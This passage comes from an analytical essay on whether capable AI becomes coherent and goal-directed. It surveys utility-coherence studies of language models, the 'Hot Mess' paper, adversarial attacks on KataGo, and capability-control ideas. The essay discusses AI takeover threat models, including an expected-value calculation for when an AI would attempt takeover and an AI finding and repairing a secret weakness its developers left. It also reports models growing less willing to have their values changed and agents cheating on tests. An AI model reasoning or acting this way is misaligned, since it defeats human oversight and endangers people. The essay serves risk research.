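$U$ scores whole histories, whereas the money pump assumes that the system cares only about what it ends up with. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back also ends up where they started, but they wanted the trip. To get from coherence to danger, the argument needs the further premise that the system cares about future outcomes, such as how much money it has. That premise may well be true of systems that developers train to achieve results, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics, which was Shah's only point. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*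 calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety often say that, according to certain theorems, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it in some way and better in none. Thornley looked up the theorems they cite and found that none of them says this. The best known, by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

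- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which gamble is better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gambles between X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

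The theorem doesn't mention losing money. The money pump is a separate argument for the conditions, and it makes assumptions of its own.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it might still have no preference, which Thornley calls a "preferential gap". An agent with such gaps can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

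A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent has the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album because it doesn't prefer either. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar. The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can plan for them, the agent never has to act against a preference to follow this policy.

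The agent with the loop still loses its $3 a round if it accepts every trade. But removing the loop would not by itself make it a maximiser, because it might still have gaps. Thornley finds that Omohundro's 2007 derivation mistakenly ignored completeness, the condition that rules out gaps. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps he finds compelling. Thornley replies that the pump for completeness fails against the policy, and that Gustafsson's pumps for the other conditions assume completeness. Gustafsson was also asking what rationality requires, not what advanced AI will be like.

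The policy's drawback is that the agent must remember everything it has turned down. No theorem can settle whether real systems would learn such a policy or simply fill in the gaps in their preferences.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks Shah's argument proves less than people often take it to. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she points out that an argument can show that some behaviour is more likely without ruling anything out. She also distinguishes behaviour that could be coherent from a system that is coherent inside. For example, suppose two parked cars each hold a couple. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is much more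 likely to drive off eventually.

Grace's example of an AI in conflict with itself is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then switches to evening-only access to save $1. The owner now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sensible. But if the assistant's goals are to save money and get a better membership, and it weighs them inconsistently, both it and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency. A competitor without the flaw also has an advantage. Grace expects such repairs usually to make a system pursue its existing goals more effectively, and rarely to give it a goal such as twitching.

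She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still fail simple tests, such as the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both sides, so this pair of preferences violates the independence axiom.

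A system that tries to make its preferences consistent may fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a loop, because it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

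She also doubts that a useful system has to be close to a maximiser. No physical system can maximise utility exactly, because the calculation is far too large, so real systems lie on a range from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A household robot could consist of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably and have no tendency to become more coherent, since none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself. Customers also have a reason to prefer less extreme systems if maximisers are as hard to control as many people fear.

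### Which flaws would a system remove?

The discussion of Krueger's post produced examples on both sides. Krueger began with a classifier, a program trained to label examples correctly. Suppose 5% of its test images are too blurred for anyone to tell whether they show a cat or a dog. It can only guess at those, so it will get about 97.5% right at best. If it replaced the test set with pictures of cats and always answered "cat", it would get 100%. A system that pursued accuracy above all else would do this if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary classifiers don't, even when they have the opportunity. Making them better at classifying images has not led them to try to change which images they see.

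This is evidence against a strong version of the thesis, though the training method explains much of it. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to answer better on the examples it gets, but doesn't reward it for influencing which examples come next. Other training methods do reward this kind of influence. One reader recalled a simulated robot that was designed without lasting memory but seemed to learn, through training, to store information in the position of its arms.

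A reader called dxu argued that an intelligent agent tends to remove its own irrationality. For example, an agent might be perfectly rational except that its makers have fixed its belief that 51 is prime at a probability of 1. No evidence can change this, because updating a probability of 1 always gives 1. When the agent designs a successor, it has no reason to fix the belief there too, since it expects any intelligent system to work out that 51 is prime. The successor does the arithmetic, finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and so avoids the error.

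However, a careful agent would test its successor before switching it on. If the successor answered that 51 was divisible by 3, the original would be certain that it had found a bug, and might change the successor to share its mistake. The error disappears only if the agent doesn't check that fact. dxu also acknowledged that the example involves an almost perfectly rational agent with one small flaw added, and may not apply to systems as muddled as people.

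Some flaws would probably survive any amount of self-improvement. Another reader imagined an agent that cares only about the next hour. If it built a successor, it would want the successor to care about that same hour, not whichever hour came next. Long after the hour had ended, the successor might still be devoting enormous resources to time travel, or worrying that its clock was wrong. The agent would have become more consistent and much more powerful, but its goals would be no more sensible.

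Krueger compared this to infinite numbers in set theory. Adding 1 to a finite number always gives another finite number, so counting up from 1 never reaches ω, the first infinite number. To get to ω + 1 by adding 1, you have to start at ω. Likewise, an agent might keep improving itself without ever reaching a kind of reasoning that it had no way to recognise as better. Krueger warned that rationality isn't really a single scale, but said random changes and selection might push a system over a boundary that self-improvement would never cross.

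The convergent rationality thesis holds that systems tend to become goal-seeking. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought there was no such general tendency, though a system whose goals drifted might acquire dangerous goals or inclinations by chance. After hearing dxu's examples, he listed six exceptions. For instance, conflicting goals may compete until one wins, a system may delete a preference that defeats itself, and selection among self-copying AIs would favour whatever spreads. He also accepted that a system that already had a goal in the real world would probably get better at pursuing it, including by removing its own errors. That is most of what is required for Omohundro's argument, provided that the system has such a goal.

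### Agents that training might find

The inner-optimiser argument is an attempt to explain how a system could acquire a goal that nobody gave it. Modern AI developers choose a task and a large network, and a training process repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to improve its score. They don't write the AI's behaviour by hand. The argument is that for a complex enough task, the simplest network that does well may contain an agent, or at least a process that searches for ways to achieve something.

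Suppose a network must find its way out of any maze that has 100 places where there may or may not be a wall. There are $2^{100}$ such mazes, about $10^{30}$, so no network could memorise a route for each. But a short procedure that tries paths and backs out of dead ends can solve them all, so training that favours simple solutions might find it. If every maze in training had a green exit, the procedure might search for green things instead of exits, and nobody would know until it was given a maze with a green wall.

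Krueger thought this argument was broadly correct and the best reason to worry about unintended agents. It also matters for the LawZero proof, which assumes that training does not greatly favour dangerous predictors. Predicting what people write is a complex task, and people search for ways to achieve goals.

But a search procedure is not necessarily a dangerous agent, and most are far from it. The maze-solver searches for routes through mazes and, like Google Maps, has no goal outside them. To be dangerous in the way Omohundro describes, the inner process would need goals about the real world that lasted beyond a single problem. Training would favour such goals only if they helped with the task, which is more likely for a system that runs a business for a year than for one that labels photographs. The inner process could also have many biases, so the argument gives more reason to expect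 capable systems to become agents than to expect them to become rational.

Abram Demski argued that people shouldn't have to settle this dispute before making safety plans. If there is even a 1% chance that the thesis is true, a plan that works only if it is false needs strong evidence against the thesis. Demski accepted that this standard can't apply to every technology, since testing an atomic bomb didn't require proof that it wouldn't develop goals. But AI gives some reason for concern, because known intelligent things in nature are also fairly strategic. And even if a classifier never became an agent, somebody could use the same technology to build an agent. Krueger largely agreed, but thought people should aim to reduce the risk as fast as possible, which could mean making risky methods somewhat safer instead of looking only for solutions that deserve high confidence.

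### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, directly tested whether language models' preferences are coherent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked which outcome each model preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the question for each pair, in both orders, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

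They then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers. In their model, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ is one point better than $y$ and both spreads are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

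The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. Loops like the one in the money pump became rarer, and in the largest models the chance of finding one among three outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models picked their own highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed in future, as Omohundro would predict, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

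These are answers to questionnaires, and a system can describe consistent preferences without acting on them. The models learned from human writing, in which most people prefer a pet parrot to a broken leg, so a good imitation of an ordinary person would also produce few loops. Mazeika and colleagues think the models are doing more than imitating, partly because the utilities could be read from the models' internal activity. That shows that the models represent how good an outcome is, but a good imitator would presumably need to do that too.

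One of their results counts against the thesis. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. A consistent agent discounts the future exponentially, by the same percentage for each month of delay. GPT-4o, like most people, discounted it hyperbolically, and this pattern fitted better as models grew. Suppose that a sum $A$ delayed by $t$ months is worth $A/(1+0.5t)$ today. Then $1,300 in a month is worth $867, so the agent takes $1,000 now. But $1,300 in 13 months is worth $173 and $1,000 in 12 months only $143, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, it will change its mind. This is the kind of conflict between present and future preferences that Krueger offered Shah as an example of irrationality, and it became clearer in more capable models. (The main analysis left out models whose answers were too erratic to give a curve.)

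### Do smarter models make less consistent mistakes?

Research published a year later seemed to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

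Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts were about as accurate as the shorter half, but their errors were much less consistent.

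The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the result for the hardest questions was very noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. The paper also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, machines, people and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

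Averaging several attempts reduces error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance. If an error of 1 consists of 0.2 bias and 0.8 variance, averaging eight independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence from 80% to 33%. But an agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

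RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. For example, a model that pursued its goals almost perfectly would count as highly incoherent if its tiny errors were nearly all variance, and a broken model would count as coherent if it always gave the same answer.

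On a single programming test, better models automatically score as more incoherent. If a model fails the test with probability $p$, its squared error is $p$, its squared bias is $p^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is $1-p$. A model that fails half the time scores 50%, and one that fails once in 100 attempts scores 99%. This effect can't explain the finding about length, because models fail more often on long tasks, which should have lowered their error-incoherence.

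RobertM also thought that the paper's emphasis was selective, since larger models were no less coherent in most of the experiments. One of the authors replied that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons. Those two were the survey and the small imitation networks, however, and the third, which had a mixed result, was the only one that used ordinary language models. The authors conceded that some of their wording had overstated what the results meant for AI safety, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used the word "incoherence", which the revised paper replaces with "error-incoherence".

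*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length too. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. If so, answers from longer attempts would scatter more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The link between length and scattered errors looks solid, but its cause is unclear.

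### How both findings can hold

The two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for one-letter answers about their preferences and checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. Hägele and colleagues looked only at mistakes, often after long reasoning, and checked whether a model made the same ones each time. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of steps. Its one-step answers will be consistent 99% of the time, but only 37% of its 100-step attempts will be free of errors. If a better model makes an error in 0.1% of steps, 90% of its 100-step attempts will be free of errors. Consistency can therefore improve as models become more capable and still decline as the number of steps grows.

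Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error due to variance, can rise even as the model becomes more consistent overall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, while a large one has 0.02 and 0.06. Error-incoherence is 40% for the small model and 75% for the large one, even though the large model's answers vary much less and its total error is 0.08 rather than 0.50.

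Later experiments also suggest that coherence depends on what is measured. Potash found consistent probabilities in some current models but not in others. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, so error-incoherence would be only 6% if cheating counted as the error. Hägele and colleagues had warned that bias might dominate where the training objective was badly specified. Vaid's test, which no honest program could pass, was also badly specified, though the fault was in the task rather than the training.

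Models seem to be becoming more coherent in some respects without converging on rationality in general. Training removes inconsistencies that lower a model's score, so developers can expect fewer blunders on long tasks. It has much less effect on inconsistencies that don't lower the score. For example, a language model may have learned from people to discount the future hyperbolically, and it loses no money by doing so. Such a bias could persist at any level of capability unless the system had both a reason to remove it and the means.

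## Can a badly biased system still overpower people?

Flaws that persist however capable a system becomes would protect people only if they hindered something the system had to do to win. Krueger doubted that they would. He told Shah that intelligence has many facets, and that an AI that was superhuman in many of them, though only a small fraction of the total, could outmanoeuvre people strategically even if it was much less rational than they are. Krueger expected such systems to have serious flaws, but to think much faster than people and to be very good at the skills that matter in a conflict.

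Shah wanted somebody to name a specific threat first, and compared the worry to the possibility that aliens left a weapon under the Earth's surface that will explode tomorrow. Krueger thought the point was to be warier, especially of systems that look benign, because people may have no good way to detect such dangers. The alien comparison fits grey goo better than it fits biased systems, because people are themselves capable agents with serious biases.

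### The human example

Humans are "hopelessly irrational" by the standards of traditional economics (economist Herbert Gintis, quoted in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's *(Ir)rationality in AI*, 2023). Yet they have taken over most of the planet and exterminated many other species, often without meaning to. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow relative of the manatee, within 27 years of its discovery by European explorers.

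Some apparent biases are useful shortcuts. Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough, because finding the best one would take too much time or thought. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that counting the reasons for and against something, without weighing them, works well in many settings, and that learning programs deliberately take random actions to find out whether something better exists. Krueger acknowledged that biases are hard to tell apart from good rules of thumb, so some human irrationality may have helped people to dominate.

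A hunter only has to be right about a few things, such as where the animals will be tomorrow, and the sea cows could not take advantage of their hunters' mistakes. People fighting an AI, however, would know about bluffing, overconfidence and money pumps, and could search for its weaknesses.

Conflicts between groups of people are a closer comparison. Columbus sailed west because he thought the Earth was much smaller than it is, and he insisted for years that he had reached Asia. His errors didn't make Spanish weapons or imported diseases any less deadly to the people of the Caribbean. Within a few decades, conquest, forced labour and disease had killed most of them. The case supports Krueger, although the diseases, which have no beliefs, did much of the killing.

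Humans also owe their dominance to societies. Scientists check one another's results, and firms that misjudge their customers go bankrupt, so other people often correct one person's bias. An AI could run as many copies of itself as a society has people, but the copies would share its blind spots. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors, three independent reviewers will together miss only 0.1%, while three with identical blind spots will still miss 10%.

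Finally, dominating a species is easier than exterminating it. People have tried to get rid of rats for centuries. They did eradicate smallpox, but the final campaign took about ten years and changed its methods as it went. The sea cows were few, slow and confined to a small area. The human example is therefore good evidence that a biased species can take control from others, and much weaker evidence that it could kill every member of a numerous, widespread and resourceful one. (The next section considers whether that would take an opponent that adapts.)

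### Odd goals and moving horizons

Some apparent flaws are only unusual preferences. When Krueger suggested that an AI with a limited time horizon might be irrational, Shah answered that people have limited goals too. Someone may want one Olympic medal and care much less about a second, or want ice cream in the next half hour and care little about it after that. A person can pursue such narrow goals consistently.

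A horizon that moves forward is different. Let $r_k$ be the reward an AI receives on day $k$. An AI with a fixed deadline $T$ and an AI that always looks $H$ days ahead value the future on day $t$ as follows:

$$V_t^{\text{fixed}}=\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k,\qquad V_t^{\text{moving}}=\sum_{k=t}^{t+H} r_k.$$

Suppose an AI must choose on Tuesday between 10 points on Wednesday and 30 points on Thursday. If it counts only points that arrive within the next two days, then on Monday it counts the 10 but not the 30, so it would give up a point to commit itself to the 10. On Tuesday it counts the 30 as well, so it gives up another point to cancel the commitment and takes the 30. It ends up two points worse off than if it had never made the commitment. An AI with a fixed deadline of Wednesday night would choose the 10 points on both days. It would miss the 30 points, but they don't count towards its goal,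 and it would never work against its own earlier plans.

Krueger doubted that keeping track of the date would remove the AI's inconsistency. Versions of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, have the same problem when their horizon is finite, even though they take their whole history into account.

An inconsistent AI can still be a formidable opponent. Many chess programs search a limited number of moves ahead, make a move, and then search about as far from the new position, so their horizon keeps moving. The best of these programs beat every human, because they estimate how good the position is at the edge of the search and use that estimate to account for everything that comes later.

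How far ahead an AI looks matters far more than the fact that its horizon moves forward with time. If taking over the world needed a year of preparation, an AI that always looked a million years ahead would still value the result, and its inconsistencies would concern events in the remote future. An AI that always looked five seconds ahead would have no reason to prepare. Both are irrational in the same way, but the irrationality is likely to make only the second one safer.

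### A blind spot in superhuman Go

The best evidence that a superhuman system can have a disastrous weakness comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations.

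Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversary programs to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. When KataGo played without searching, the first adversary won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change. They then trained another adversary, which exposed a more serious flaw. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

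This adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

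The adversary itself loses to amateur Go players. Human experts can also copy its method. One of the researchers learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but a new one beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at a moderate level of search. It used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. Another adversary returned to rings and won 56% of games against a version from May 2024,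 even with a lot of search.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defence, still beat the defended KataGo in 81% of games. This attack nearly stopped working when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, but a different adversary, trained for longer, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched far more. The third defence was a new Go program with another type of neural network. An adversary beat it in 78% of games, so the flaw is not limited to KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning by self-play causes it. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the adversaries were "still pretty weak" and that the team had beaten them fairly easily.

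In ordinary play, humans are still far behind. The world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Shin chose the head start because people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game and won the next two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, so the match didn't test whether KataGo is still vulnerable to ring attacks. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known imperfections of such programs.

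These results are encouraging for people, because they show that a weak player can beat a superhuman one by knowing where it goes wrong. But the attackers had advantages that people might not have in a real conflict. They could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and losing did them no harm. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single graphics chip. Hobbyists and professionals had also been playing KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the flaw, and until somebody found it, the flaw didn't make KataGo a less dangerous opponent.

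Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. Developers have copies of their own models to experiment on, so they could search for such flaws before release. They would then need to keep finding flaws that mattered. A Go program has to answer whatever its opponent plays, but an AI with many ways of reaching its goal might never need to do something it does badly.

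### Plans with 500 steps

Training by self-play leaves gaps even when no opponent is looking for mistakes. Connect Four is simple enough that computers have solved it completely. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu found that a program trained by self-play played it strongly but couldn't keep to the best line of play.

Small gaps can ruin a long plan unless the system notices its mistakes and repairs them. Suppose that a plan has $n$ steps, that the system makes an error in a share $e$ of them, and that it catches and fixes a share $c$ of its errors. If any uncorrected error ruins the plan, the chance of success is

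$$P=\bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

On a 500-step task, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its errors succeeds 0.7% of the time. If it catches and fixes 95% of its errors, it succeeds about 78% of the time.

| Share of errors fixed | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 86% | 50% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 95% |

A system can therefore make many mistakes and still carry out long plans, but it has to notice most of them. Noticing them is a kind of rationality, because the system has to change its beliefs when the evidence shows that something has gone wrong. It may need little of the other kinds of rationality, since the calculation doesn't require consistent preferences, a sensible attitude to gambles or true beliefs about matters outside the plan.

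The system could also make up for poor reliability by trying many times. With a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, about 105 independent attempts would give it an even chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts might work for breaking into computers, where many failures go unnoticed. They would be much harder to make in an attack on humanity, because an early failure could alert people to the danger.

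The calculation treats errors as random, but a blind spot causes consistent ones. Suppose that a tenth of the system's errors come from a misunderstanding that also affects its checks. Even if the system fixes every other error, it still makes an average of one uncorrectable error per 1,000 steps, and completes the plan 61% of the time. If the misunderstanding always affects one essential step, the plan fails however often the system tries. KataGo checked its moves very thoroughly, searching ten million positions for each, but still lost to the ring most of the time. Random mistakes therefore give people little protection from a system that can check its work or try again, but a consistent blind spot could protect them well if it affected something the system couldn't avoid doing.

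### Which biases would protect people?

Whether a bias makes a system safer depends on what it stops the system from doing, or leads it to do.

| Bias | Usual effect | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Short time horizon | Protects people, because slow preparation seems pointless | The harmful act pays off quickly |
| Narrow search | Protects people, because some harmful strategies never come up | A person or another AI suggests one |
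| Favouring its own work | Protects people a little, because it misses its own mistakes | A different system checks the work |
| Inconsistent tastes | Little difference | Somebody finds a way to exploit them |
| Isolated false belief, such as that 51 is prime | Little difference | A plan depends on it |
| Overconfidence | Adds danger, because it attempts things that will probably fail | Early failures warn people |
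| Erratic choice of goals | Adds danger, because it is hard to predict or deter | It drops its plans before finishing them |

Overconfidence is the clearest case of irrationality making a system more dangerous. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 points, continued cooperation with people at 20, and a failed takeover at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20%. If the real chance is 1%, an AI that judges this correctly will cooperate, while one that estimates 30% will try and almost certainly fail. But if 100 such systems made the same mistake, and their attempts were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

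That figure assumes that people do nothing after the first few attempts. A clumsy failure might be their best warning, so overconfident systems could make the world safer if the early ones were too weak to do lasting harm. But overconfident systems would be worse than accurate ones if even a failed attempt killed millions of people.

A system that chooses its goals erratically may still pursue them competently. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a forum post written when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was getting angry with users, argues that language models are rational only because they imitate rational writing, and that this rationality is brittle because a model might start to imitate something else. The post imagines a superintelligence that hacks into the Pentagon because it arbitrarily chose to, not as a step towards another goal. It might also attack somebody for insulting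 it, in imitation of an angry character.

A common reason for optimism is that people can often make a deal with a selfish but rational opponent, or deter it by threatening something it values. Neither method works well on a system whose goals depend on the last thing somebody said to it.

The post also accepts that developers seem able to train out emotional behaviour fairly easily. One reader objected that models might already be developing their own ways of reasoning instead of imitating people's. Rewarding models for completing tasks, as developers now do, probably makes their competence less dependent on imitation, though it doesn't ensure that they choose good goals.

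Erratic goals also make long projects harder to complete. If a system has a 1% chance each day of abandoning its current goal, it has a 0.7% chance of keeping that goal for 500 days. Erratic systems are therefore most worrying when they can do great harm quickly, for instance because somebody has given them control of weapons.

### Limiting rationality on purpose

If some biases protect people, developers could build them in. *Let's Talk About "Convergent Rationality"* describes irrationality as a form of "capability control", which means making an AI safer by limiting what it can do. A developer might give the AI a short time horizon, restrict the hypotheses or plans it can consider, or hard-code a false model of its surroundings. If this worked, people could build very intelligent and useful systems without solving every technical problem of alignment. The main difficulty would then be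 getting everyone to adopt the limits.

A short horizon would barely affect a system doing a short task, such as translating a page, but it would severely hinder one running a company, and customers would want the limit removed. Competition between developers would make the limit hard to keep, just as it makes human oversight hard to keep.

A short horizon can also fail as a safeguard while it is still in place. A system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person can do about six weeks' worth of human thinking in an hour. And an AI that cared about how much money or computing power it had at the end of each hour might keep acquiring more, for the same reason that a chess program with a limited search still builds up a strong position. Its behaviour could look very much like the pursuit of a long-term plan, even though it had none.

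Training could make a short-sighted system act as if it planned ahead. A young squirrel buries nuts before it has seen a winter, because squirrels that did so left more descendants. Similarly, if developers kept whichever short-sighted models produced the best results after a year, they might select for habits that pay off in the long run, even though no model cared about anything beyond the next hour. To prevent this, the developers would have to select models on short-term results, as well as limit how far ahead the models' goals extend.

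Restrictions on what a system can consider may also fail if the system can use resources in its environment. Krueger thought that an AI with too narrow a range of hypotheses might widen it this way, much as a simulated robot seemed to use the position of its arms to store memories. An AI that can't think of a strategy might read about it, or call another program that can think of it.

False beliefs are riskier still, because they affect everything that depends on them. Suppose developers make a power-grid controller unable to consider that it might be switched off, so that it has no reason to resist. It will also not prepare to hand over to a human operator, so switching it off may cause a blackout.

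Developers might instead leave a secret weakness in the system, like KataGo's blind spot for rings, so that they could defeat it in an emergency if it turned against them. This would not make the system less useful day to day. But anyone who discovered the weakness could exploit it, including criminals and rival governments. The system might discover it too, and Tseng and colleagues found that training a Go program against any one known attack takes little compute. The weakness would therefore have to stay secret from a system that might be able to read its developers' files, and the developers could not test it often without giving it away.

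## Does ending humanity take an opponent that adapts?

A system that can read its developers' files might find a secret weakness in itself and repair it. Grey goo and simple computer worms can't do this, so they keep behaving the same way even after people find a way to stop them. People respond to threats, and only an agent would plan around their response. This is a good reason to think only an agent could end humanity.

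Carlsmith, a philosopher, contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread or to stop anyone cleaning it up. An AI that sought power over people would be trying to do both, perhaps with more intelligence than they have. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are closer comparisons, but says they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence. An AI that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't defend that power when people try to take it away. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain it in time.

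Adapting would matter most near the end, when the remaining people had scattered. Suppose that 1,000 groups survive on islands, at polar stations and in bunkers, and that a process destroys each group with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that it kills everyone is

$$P(\text{extinction})=q^{1000}.$$

If $q$ is 99%, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 23,000. An agent could look for the survivors and attack them again. A second attack that was just as effective would raise $q$ to 99.99% and the chance of extinction to about 90%. A mindless process hits the survivors again only if something happens to bring it back, as when a disease persists in animals.

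### RAND's three scenarios

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied in 2025 whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues tried to refute the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count anything short of extinction.

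They concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to end humanity. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions couldn't reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland.

Pathogens looked more dangerous, and the team could not rule out that an AI could use them to cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

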